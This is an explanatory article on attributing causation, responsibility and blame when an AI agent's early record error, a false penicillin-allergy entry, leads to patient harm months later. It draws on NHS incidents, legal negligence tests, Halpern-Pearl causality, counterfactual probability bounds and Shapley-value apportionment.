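# Assigning blame when an early AI error causes harm much later

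## Early errors, late harms and the questions asked about them

A bad choice that an AI system makes early in a long task may do no damage until weeks or months later, after other software and other people have acted on it. Assigning blame means tracing the harm back to the choices behind it, then deciding how much of it to attribute to each choice and to each person or company. Computer scientists, philosophers, accident investigators and lawyers all have methods for this, but they developed them for different purposes, and the methods do not always lead to the same culprit.

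In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent in January to fill in the record of a patient who is allergic to penicillin. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that reads documents, writes to databases and takes other actions without a person directing each step. The agent records "no penicillin allergy", and a nurse signs off the entry without checking it against the source documents. In April a newer version replaces the agent's model. In September a second model, working from the record, proposes penicillin for the same patient. Staff give the drug, and the allergic reaction injures the patient.

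Mistakes of this sort already appear in real records. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, has warned that AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes, get drug names and diagnoses wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, the English health service uses 27 such tools, and one of them recorded a drug with a similar name instead of the one prescribed. In Ontario, the auditor general reviewed tests of 20 approved scribes on two simulated consultations. All 20 had accuracy or completeness problems, and 12 recorded information incorrectly, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*.

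### Three moments, and some vocabulary

Three dates matter in the hospital case: when the agent makes the error, when it becomes too late to correct, and when somebody can see it. The agent makes the error in January. It becomes too late to correct in September, when the patient receives the drug, and the reaction reveals it soon after. From January to September, the entry is easy to correct, but nobody relying on it can see that it is wrong.

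The gaps between these moments vary considerably from case to case. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) marked all three separately in failed runs of coding agents. They found that the first outward sign of trouble often came only after the point of no return, though it can also come earlier, while there is still time to act. Their point of no return is the point after which the agent did not recover, which does not prove that it could not have.

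Engineers call the recorded sequence of states, observations and actions in one run of a system a *trajectory*. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including facts the system can't access, such as the patient's actual allergy. An *observation* is the part of the state the system can see, which in September is a false database entry. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has seen. Policies are usually probabilistic, so the same agent with the same documents might have got the allergy right on another day. The *outcome* is the result under examination, here the injury. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in this particular case if one thing had been different, such as if the patient's allergy had been on the record in September. Whether false allergy entries raise the number of injuries across a thousand patients is a separate question.

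These terms don't quite fit the hospital case. The agent's trajectory ended in January and looked like a success, since the form was complete and signed. The injury is part of another system's trajectory. Only one database field and several people, whose reasoning no trajectory recorded, connect the two.

### Why delay makes attribution hard

One difficulty in blaming an early error for a late harm is that other people could have prevented the harm. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (November 2025) warned hospitals and surgeries about staff who had recorded a penicillin allergy as an allergy to penicillamine, a drug for Wilson's disease and severe rheumatoid arthritis. Record sharing can then copy the wrong entry from one care setting to the next without anyone making a new mistake. A search of incident databases for 2021 to 2023 found 315 relevant reports. In one, a nursing home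 patient known to be allergic received penicillin and died. Staff had recorded all the others as low or no harm, which NHS England attributes to healthcare workers spotting the problem in time. These are only reported incidents, so one in 315 is not a death rate, but someone usually seems to catch the error. When nobody does and a patient dies, the wrong entry and the failure to catch it both explain the death, and a longer chain of events includes more of these failures.

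Chance events also accumulate between the error and the harm. For our patient to be harmed, they had to need an antibiotic, and the second model had to propose penicillin over the alternatives. Someone with the same false entry who stays healthy comes to no harm. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in machine learning, where feedback is late and noisy and carries little information about what produced it, so a lucky result is hard to tell from a well-judged one. As tasks grow more complex, any single action also accounts for less of the result.

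The model was updated in April, so an investigator who gives the January documents to the current agent in September is testing a different policy. If the agent gets the allergy right, that may only mean that the newer model is better. The investigator can't faithfully repeat the January run unless somebody kept the old model, what it read and the settings it ran under.

Records can fail even over short periods. Margaret McNaughton died in a Wolverhampton hospital in December 2024, eleven days after her admission, and the inquest named penicillin anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, among the causes. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Coroner issues warning after fatal penicillin treatment*, which does not mention AI, reports that her GP record and a hospital web portal both noted an earlier reaction to penicillin. Her admission record, however, listed no known drug allergies, and the coroner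 could not establish where that information had come from. McNaughton had reportedly denied having any allergies when paramedics asked, and the triage nurse recorded the same denial. If an inquest could not trace one line of a record after an eleven-day hospital stay, tracing one across eight months and a change of software would probably be difficult.

Meanwhile, the last event is easy to see. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can carry on silently. The later steps may each look sensible. For example, giving penicillin to a patient with an infection and no recorded allergy is ordinary medicine, and people see the person who gave it.

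Blame then tends to fall on the nearest human operator. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) collects two terms for a person in this position. One is "liability sink", often because the operator is the easiest person to sue. The other is "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs blame for a wider failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision. For example, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary falsely said he had diabetes. NHS officials described it as a one-off human error. A person may well have missed a chance to correct the summary, but that does not explain why the summary included diabetes in the first place.

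### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

Some of the confusion arises because "responsible" covers several different relations. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, separate four of them. *Causal responsibility* means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or biggest one. *Role-responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. *Legal liability* is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. They divide *moral responsibility* further. A person is the author of an outcome if they caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. To deserve blame for it, they must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

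On this account, the January agent was a cause of the injury and had a task, but it was not responsible in any other sense. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be neither liable nor morally responsible, since no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. The nurse had a duty to check and, by not checking, became a cause. Whether the nurse deserves blame depends on facts the story leaves out, such as whether the source documents were within reach and how many other entries needed a signature that shift. Porter and colleagues argue that a duty should be achievable with the support available and should not conflict with the person's other duties. A sign-off step that nobody has time to perform properly fails both conditions, and attention should then move to whoever designed it.

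On their scheme, being a cause is necessary but never sufficient for liability or moral authorship. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), however, allows that some forms of moral responsibility do not always involve causation, such as those that follow from social norms and expectations. An example might be a hospital director who apologises for an error made before their appointment.

Blame depends on what a person knew, but causation does not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who treats a patient with a drug that causes the patient's death. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, blame may be out of place, though a court might care more about what the doctor should have known. Chockler and Halpern score how far an action was responsible for an outcome, then define blame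 as the expected score across the situations that the person considered possible before acting.

Chockler and Halpern's firing squad example shows how responsibility and blame can differ. Ten excellent marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows who has the live bullets. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, yet each of the ten has blame 1/10. So blame in this sense can fall on people who caused nothing. A nurse on another ward who signed off unchecked entries that happened to be correct is in much the same position as a marksman with a blank. By contrast, a prescriber in September who had no reason to doubt the record may be a cause of the injury but carry very little blame. As Chockler and Halpern say, their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the person, so a person's degree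 of blame is not enough to establish whether they acted wrongly.

### Four questions about one chain

Which of these notions matters depends on what the inquirer means to do with the answer.

An engineer training a model wants to know which actions to make more likely and which less. Researchers call this *credit assignment*, where credit includes blame. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 asked how to distribute the credit for a success among the very many decisions that went into it. Minsky thought that giving each of a million decisions in a won chess game a millionth of the credit would work only if the decisions were sufficiently independent of each other. Sutton's 1984 thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, took up the version of the problem concerned with time. Reinforcement learning is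 training by reward and penalty. Barto, who worked with Sutton on early systems of this kind, explained that the difficulty arises because actions have delayed consequences, so an evaluation at any moment generally applies to everything the system has done so far.

The engineer cares about how the policy behaves across many runs. A false allergy entry is a bad action even when the patient stays well, so the engineer would want to discourage it every time. One injury in September is a poor signal for doing that, especially since the team replaced the model in April.

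A developer repairing a system examines a single failed run to find which agent went wrong and at which step. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing agent failures, frames the task this way and looks for the decisive error, the one whose correction would have rescued the result. Several steps can pass that test at once. In the hospital example, a correct entry in January, a proper check by the nurse or a different proposal from the second model would have prevented the injury. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the usual convention of choosing the earliest such error, which here is the agent's entry. This convention is sensible for repairs, but the test itself doesn't require it.

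Small changes in the wording of the question can change which step is blamed. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents that carry out physical experiments, attributes a failed run to the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. Read strictly, that rule places the failure in September rather than January, because for eight months any competent check would still have saved the patient. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the origin, the earliest step at which the state went off course in a way that led to the failure. If the agent first misread a scanned letter and later filled in the form, the origin is the misreading.

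A safety investigator wants to prevent a repeat and may have little interest in who did what. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (2022) gives the purpose of responding to incidents as learning and improving patient safety. Porter and colleagues cite separate NHS guidance that advises investigators against using the word "cause" because it is associated with blame and liability. They think this worry is overdone, because blame requires much more than causation. The penicillamine alert shows what such an inquiry can produce. In some prescribing systems, a clinician who types "penicill" into the drug-name search gets penicillamine as the only option, because penicillin is a drug group and is listed separately. NHS England told organisations to find and review the affected records, and to work with suppliers on warnings and better search terms.

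The McNaughton inquest found fault with both the prescriber and the hospital trust. The coroner found no evidence that the prescriber had made any allergy checks, called this a "gross failure" and recorded that neglect had contributed to the death. The coroner also criticised the trust for relying on individual clinicians, a problem that disciplining the prescriber would not fix. In its reply, Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (2025) summarised that concern as a lack of guidance on how staff should check or record a patient's allergy status, who should do it and where.

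A court deciding who pays works under tighter rules. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, claimants usually sue for negligence. According to Porter and colleagues, they must establish that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. On causation, courts commonly begin with the but-for test, under which they consider whether the injury would have happened without the breach. The agent cannot be a defendant, so the claimant has to sue the nurse, the hospital or the companies that supplied the software. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having been careless itself, so the hospital could have to pay for the nurse's omission even if the developer repairs only the agent. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can also be liable without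 proof of carelessness.

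## When an early action counts as a cause

Courts start from the but-for test, as do most formal definitions of causation, many of which are attempts to repair it. Under the test, an action is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it, so the hospital agent's false entry, the nurse's sign-off and the September proposal all count. An outcome can have several causes, so this is not a defect in the test.

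### Two cases that defeat the but-for test

The test doesn't work when something else would have caused the same harm. Suppose the patient's GP surgery had also sent the hospital a false report of no allergy, and either that report or the agent's entry would be enough for the second model to propose penicillin. Correcting only one of them would leave the other in place, so neither error passes the test and it looks as if neither caused the injury. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough.

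In *pre-emption*, one process causes the outcome, but a backup would have caused it otherwise. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test even though her rock plainly did the damage.

In a hospital version, an old database might also list the patient as having no allergy, and a nightly job might overwrite any entry that conflicts with that database. The agent's false entry matches the database, so the job leaves it alone. If the agent had correctly recorded the allergy, the job would have replaced that entry with the same false one by morning. The agent's developer could then argue that the mistake made no difference. But the September model read the agent's entry, which the nightly job never changed.

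### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles both cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The definition uses a *structural causal model*, a list of variables, each with an equation that calculates its value from its causes. Factors outside the model, such as whether the patient catches an infection, make up the *context*. Once the context is set, the equations determine everything else. An analyst can replace one equation with a chosen value, for example by setting the January entry to "allergic", and recalculate whatever depends on it.

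For a given model and context, an event or combination of events is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: The event and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if those variables keep the values they actually had and the event is different, the outcome does not happen.
- AC3: No smaller part of the event meets AC1 and AC2.

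AC2 is the main condition. When no variables are frozen, it is the but-for test, so any single but-for cause is also an actual cause. The frozen variables are called the *contingency*. Together with the alternative value of the event, they form a *witness*, the imagined case that shows the event to be a cause.

In the nightly job example, an analyst can freeze the fact that the job did nothing, correct the agent's entry, and find that the patient is unharmed, so the agent's entry is an actual cause. Suzy's throw is a cause for the same reason. If the analyst freezes the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no frozen fact makes the bottle's breaking depend on it.

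In 2015, Halpern added the requirement to freeze variables at their actual values. The 2001 version let analysts suppose things that never happened. In one problem case, A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner dead. The 2001 version counted A's loading of the gun as a cause of death, because one could suppose that B had fired and C had not. Under the 2015 version, loading the gun is not a cause, and neither would be a false allergy entry that nobody relied on.

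The answer is less satisfying in cases of overdetermination. Changing only the agent's entry would not prevent the harm, because the surgery's report would stay the same, so the cause is the pair of errors and each error is only "part of a cause". Halpern thinks that when people ordinarily speak of causes, they often mean parts of causes. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of such combinations. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

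The answer also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the forest fire model has extra variables recording whether the fire started from lightning alone, from the match alone or from both, the lightning becomes a cause by itself. Halpern considers this a strength, since including those variables shows that the analyst is interested in how the fire started. In a dispute over an injury it looks more like a weakness, because two experts could agree on every fact and still disagree about the cause. Halpern concedes that no one can convincingly prove a definition right, only show that it is useful.

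Omissions are a further problem. The nurse did not check the entry, but neither did the hospital's finance director, and a check by either would have prevented the injury. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, responded to several kinds of counterexample by adding a theory of what normally happens. In a later version of this idea, an imagined case can show that something was a cause only if that case is at least as normal as what really happened. It is normal for a nurse to check an entry but not for a finance director to do so, so only the nurse's omission would be a cause. This matches intuition, but someone has to decide what is normal, perhaps on a ward where nobody has time to check.

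### Recomputing a past run

Halpern's examples come with their equations, but a real AI system's behaviour is usually described by probabilities. The standard model is a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent in some state chooses an action, and the next state is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on both. Those probabilities give the rate of harm among patients like this one, but they don't determine what would have happened to this particular patient if the agent had acted differently.

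To ask about one patient, researchers move all the randomness into separate noise terms. The next state becomes a fixed function of the current state, the action and the noise:

S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), U(t))

Here S is the state, A the action and U the noise at each step. If the policy is probabilistic, the choice of action has its own noise term. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends this to several agents that each see only part of the situation. It adds equations for what each agent observes and for its *information state*, the information it uses to choose its next action.

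Computing a counterfactual then takes three steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false allergy entry raises a patient's chance of a serious drug injury from 0.2 to 0.5. The 0.2 is the chance of injury from the drugs patients receive instead of penicillin. Suppose also that the noise U is a random number between 0 and 1, and a patient is injured if U is below 0.5 with the false entry, or below 0.2 with a correct one.

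1. Infer the noise. This patient had a false entry and was injured, so U must be somewhere below 0.5.
2. Change one action. Set the January entry to "allergic".
3. Run the equations forward with the same noise. The patient is now injured only if U is below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

On this model, there is a 0.6 probability that the patient would not have been injured without the error. Pearl calls this the *probability of necessity*. The remaining 0.4 is the chance that this patient would have been injured anyway. Simulating a new patient with a correct entry would give a 0.2 chance of injury instead, because it would ignore the evidence that the injury provides about this patient's noise terms.

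### Why data may not settle the answer

A different equation fits the same data. Suppose a patient with a correct entry is injured if U is above 0.8, rather than below 0.2. The chance of injury is still 0.2. But this patient's U is below 0.5, so a correct entry would have prevented the injury, and the probability of necessity is 1.

The two equations differ in which patients would be injured despite a correct entry. Under the equation used in the three steps, these patients are frail and would react badly to either drug. Under the alternative, they tolerate penicillin but not its replacement. Injury rates from a trial are not enough to show which equation is right, because nobody goes through the same year twice with different records. Statisticians call such a counterfactual *not identifiable*.

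The data do limit the probability that an injury would not have happened without the error. Suppose 50 of 100 comparable patients with false entries are injured, and 20 of the same 100 would have been injured with correct entries. If all of those 20 are among the 50, then 30 of the 50 injuries would not have happened without the error, and the probability is 0.6. If none of them are, the same is true of all 50 injuries, and the probability is 1. So the probability lies between 0.6 and 1.

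If 30 patients would have been injured even with correct entries, all 30 could be among the 50 who were injured with the error. Then only 20 of the 50 injuries would have been avoided without the error, so the probability of necessity could be as low as 0.4, and it could still be as high as 1. In general, if the chance of harm is p with the error and a smaller q without it, the probability of necessity is at least (p − q)/p and at most the smaller of (1 − q)/p and 1.

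| Chance of harm without the error | Chance with the error | Lowest probability that the harm needed the error | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

In *Probabilities of Causation*, which dates from 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) proved that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions. The difference between the rows could decide a lawsuit in which the claimant must show that the error was more likely than not necessary for the harm, because the upper range is entirely above one half while the lower range extends to both sides of it. The minimum exceeds one half exactly when the error more than doubles the risk, and courts have often used a doubled risk as a criterion. Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not", because the true probability may exceed one half even when the risk has less than doubled.

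These bounds also assume a comparison between otherwise similar patients. If the hospital uses the agent mainly for patients with long, confusing histories, those patients may have more errors and more injuries for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the bounds. In the hospital case, doctors know that the patient reacted to penicillin in particular. If a correct entry would have cut the chance of that reaction from 0.5 to 0.01, the probability of necessity is at least 0.98.

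### What the Gumbel-max assumption adds

When an action has more than two possible outcomes, some mechanisms that fit the data imply strange results about what another action would have led to. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) describe an action that leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and actually leads to state 2. Under another action, the probabilities would have been 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One mechanism implies that the other action would have led to state 3, and another that fits these probabilities equally well implies state 4. State 3 is odd because the other action makes it less likely while leaving the chance of state 2 unchanged.

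Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*. The outcome can switch from the observed one to another only if the change of action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Their *Gumbel-max* model satisfies this condition. It gives each possible outcome a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The outcome with the highest score happens. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst infers random numbers consistent with what happened, keeps them, substitutes the new probabilities and sees which outcome now scores highest.

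This gives a single probability instead of a range. When there are only two outcomes, stability implies that the error never protects anyone who would otherwise have been injured. The probability of necessity is then the lowest value in its range, which is 0.6 in one of the invented cases and 0.4 in the other. A claimant in the 0.4 case would fail a "more likely than not" test, although the data are just as compatible with a probability of 1. For errors that raise the risk of a yes-or-no harm, stability therefore always favours whoever made the error. Oberst and Sontag state that no data can test this assumption.

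They intended the method for choosing cases to review. In their experiment, 1,000 simulated sepsis patients received treatment under a good policy, and a computer learned a new policy from records that left out blood glucose and diabetes. Standard estimates suggested that the new policy was better, though it was worse. The Gumbel-max method overrated the new policy just as much, but it also picked out the 10% of patients who had died and who, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. One such patient's chart showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. A reviewer could spot the flaw from that chart, but a court that accepted the model's answer would have blamed the wrong treatment.

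Other researchers doubt that Gumbel-max deserves special status. Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, propose a wider family of mechanisms and choose among them by criteria such as how much the resulting estimates vary. This makes the estimates steadier but not necessarily correct. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which Gumbel-max raises a state's probability from 0.6 to 0.65 after a run that could have reached that state but didn't. They think a possible outcome should not become more likely because it failed to occur.

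They instead compute bounds over every causal model that fits the data and meets two plausibility conditions. One is counterfactual stability, and the other rules out results like the rise to 0.65. The bounds were on average 0.08 wide in a fairly predictable navigation task and 0.55 wide in a more random version. Wide bounds also compound over several steps, which makes it harder to trace a harm through months of chance events. The researchers then used the bounds to choose better actions for past runs. In a sepsis simulation, their choices earned an average reward of 1,660 under the least favourable compatible model, compared with −85 for choices based on Gumbel-max.

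That method still takes the transition probabilities as known. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also allow for error in estimating them. They look for the fewest action changes that would have brought the expected result up to a chosen standard under every model still under consideration, and they describe these changes as a robust analogue of actual causes. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were necessary. So when an analysis based on one assumed model finds that changing a single action would have prevented a harm, more changes may have been needed. The number also depends on the standard. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action was enough to avoid the fire on most recomputed paths, but two changes were needed to reach the goal on over 60% of them.

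### When later actions respond to earlier ones

Agents react to each other, so if an early action had been different, later agents would have seen something different and might have acted differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that neither the but-for test nor the modified Halpern-Pearl definition handles these reactions properly.

In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If the assassin had held back at first, they would have poisoned the water later. The but-for test therefore counts the poisoning and the later decision not to poison, together, as the cause of death. The Halpern-Pearl definition handles this case better because it lets an analyst hold the later decision fixed, which leaves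 the poisoning as the cause.

The Halpern-Pearl definition does worse when there is a bodyguard. Suppose the bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and the assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The antidote goes into the water, the poison goes into the wine, and the victim dies. The definition lets an analyst hold the poison fixed in the wine and move the antidote there, in which case the victim survives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have switched drinks, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome. Taking normality into account doesn't help. If it is abnormal for poison and antidote to end up in the same drink, nothing counts as a cause of the death, not even the assassin's act.

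Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two properties that a good definition should have. Under *counterfactual eligibility*, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that moment in the imagined case. The assassin's later decision not to poison fails this test because the assassin would have found clean water. *Actual cause-witness minimality* rules out a combination of cause and contingency if a smaller one would be enough. The bodyguard's choice fails this test because it relies on holding the assassin's act fixed, and that act is already a cause by itself.

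Their own definition has both properties. It starts with a smallest set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if each had been either changed or held fixed. The actions in this set whose information state stays the same are the cause, and the rest are the contingency. Under this definition, the first poisoning is the cause of one death and the assassin's act is the cause of the other. In the hospital case with the nightly job, the agent's false entry is the cause and the job's inaction is the contingency.

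To see how often the definitions disagree, the researchers used Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. In their version, two agents played as a team against two partly random opponents, with hands of four to eight cards. For each hand size, they took 50 games the agents had failed to win and searched for changes to up to four plays that would have won the game. Even a simple five-card game that ended 0-0 had 19 combinations of cause and witness.

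With six cards, the two agents made 12 plays in total. In most of these games, at least two plays were part of a Halpern-Pearl cause that failed the eligibility property, and at least three were part of a but-for cause that failed it. At least four Halpern-Pearl causes failed the minimality property, and most of the games had 13 or more causes. The largest total change in the agents' responsibility scores in any game, after correcting these failures, ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the scoring method.

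These results show that the choice of definition matters in practice. They don't show which definition is right, because the researchers counted violations of properties they had proposed themselves. They also knew each agent's policy and all the noise, used Gumbel-max models, and searched exhaustively. They acknowledge that real applications would need to relax these conditions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) keeps their definition and explores ways to compute it more efficiently.

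### Objections and newer definitions

One objection applies to all of these definitions. *From Type to Token* (2026) points out that the Halpern-Pearl approach starts with a complete set of equations and a known context, and offers no way to estimate either from data. This is a particular problem when individuals differ so much that population averages are a poor guide to any one of them. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by re-running the software, but they can't re-run what the nurse did.

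Finding actual causes can also require too much computation. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first algorithm guaranteed to find every actual cause under the modified definition. It starts from the outcome that did not happen and works backwards through the equations to find what could have produced it. In tests on random models with yes-or-no variables, the algorithm was practical for up to 15 variables, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially. A long agent run with one variable per step would exceed that limit. Analysts can reduce the number of variables by grouping steps, as *CAM* (2026) does in effect when it looks for causes among the intermediate outputs of code-writing agents. However, the choice of groups may affect the answer.

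Philosophers and computer scientists still propose rival definitions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several refinements, including a family of definitions in which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. By that standard, the agent's false entry and the surgery's false report would each be a full cause of the injury instead of part of one. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that nobody has found a universal definition and that some researchers have stopped looking, instead using different definitions for different purposes.

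In *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) argue that structural equations are poorly suited to events that unfold in order. They build on earlier work that starts from a sequence of actions. In that work, the *primary cause* is the action that made the outcome true, provided nothing later reversed it, and earlier actions that made the primary cause possible are indirect causes. The 2026 paper extends this definition to outcomes that develop gradually, such as a reactor core heating up after a pipe bursts. It also proves that the extended definition agrees with a but-for test that removes the cause along with any pre-empted backups.

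In the hospital, giving the penicillin would be the primary cause, and the January entry would be an indirect cause if staff could not have given the drug without that entry. This ordering suits cases where months separate the error from the harm, but the indirect category is very broad. In one of the paper's examples, a power plant's cooling system fails, engineers repair it, and it fails again. The repair is an indirect cause of the second failure because the system had to be working before it could fail again.

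## Dividing responsibility among several decisions

In the hospital case, the agent's entry, the nurse's missed check and the September proposal all pass the but-for test. This is little help to a hospital, developer or insurer that has to divide the blame, because an action either is an actual cause or it isn't. Researchers have proposed several graded scores of responsibility, but these can give conflicting results even when there are only two errors.

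### How close an action came to being critical

Chockler and Halpern start with an election that Mr B wins 11–0. Under the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, each vote is a cause of the victory, though no single vote made a difference. They define an action's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the action. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. At 6–5, the result already depends on every vote for the winner, so k is 0 and each of those six voters scores 1, while the five who voted for the loser score 0.

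These scores can add up to more than 1, as they do for six voters who each score 1, so they are not shares of responsibility. In the hospital case, the agent's entry, the missed check and the September proposal all score 1. The score falls only when there is redundancy. If the GP surgery's false report would also have been enough to cause the injury, an analyst must suppose that one error had not happened before the other becomes critical, so each scores 1/2. The surgery's mistake therefore halves the agent's score, even though the agent's own conduct is unchanged.

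The score also ignores the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern concede that a voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both score 1, although responsibility in the second election seems more diffuse. In another of their examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear only 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. Either load alone would have been safe, so by their formula each person should score 1 (they give 1/2, apparently by mistake). They suggest weighting the variables to reflect the difference. But their weighted formula only compares an action with the other changes needed to make it critical. None are needed here, so both people would still score 1.

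### What each party could have known

Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* is the average of a person's degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability of each situation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nurse thought one entry in 100 was wrong, and that one wrong allergy entry in ten would lead to an injury. The nurse's degree of responsibility for signing off an entry is 1 if it leads to an injury and 0 otherwise. The nurse's degree of blame is therefore 0.01 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.001.

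That figure is based on what the nurse believed, not what the nurse should have known. In Chockler and Halpern's example of the doctor, a lawyer could argue that the drug's danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. Likewise, a nurse who had opened the source documents would have known that the entry was wrong, and assuming that knowledge raises the degree of blame a hundredfold, to 0.1. The formula doesn't determine which figure to use. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have considered what a person knew, what they should have known, and what they knew after the event.

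The calculation requires only possible situations and their probabilities, so an analyst can also apply it to the January agent, even if software can't be morally to blame. The agent had the source documents. Its degree of blame is also 0.1 if we judge it by what a competent reader would have learned from them, or lower if the letter about the allergy was hard to read. Judging the agent by its own beliefs would be much harder, because nobody recorded what probability it gave to an allergy, and it may not have had a stable one.

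Chockler and Halpern also show how to turn a raised risk into a sum of money, using what people know afterwards. Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so the expected cost of spraying is $30. If Glenn catches a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would have avoided it without the spray, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage comes to $100. In their model the spray never protects anyone from a cold, and this assumption gives the lowest possible probability that the spray was necessary for Glenn's cold. A court that asked whether the spray was more likely than not to have been necessary would award Glenn nothing.

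### Shares that add up

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members, does produce shares. To apply it to a harm, imagine adding the errors one at a time and noting how much each one increases the harm when it arrives. An error's Shapley value is its average increase over every possible order of arrival:

φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

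Here n is the number of errors, S is any group of errors that leaves out error i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the harm if only the errors in S happen.

The agent's false entry and the nurse's missed check cause harm only together, so v is 1 with both errors and 0 otherwise. If we add the false entry first, it contributes 0 and the missed check contributes 1. Adding them in the other order reverses these amounts, so each error averages 1/2. If the September proposal counts as a third necessary error, each gets 1/3.

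The two scores behave differently as the case changes:

| What it took to cause the injury | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| False entry and missed check together | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Either the false entry or the surgery's false report | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Either the surgery's report alone, or the false entry and missed check together | 1/2 each | 2/3 for the report, 1/6 for each of the others |

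In the last case, the surgery's report adds the harm in every order except the two in which it comes last, so its share is 4/6. That matches the intuition that an error sufficient by itself matters more than one that causes harm only in combination with others. But the Shapley value is the same in the first two cases, even though correcting the agent's entry would have saved the patient in one and made no difference in the other.

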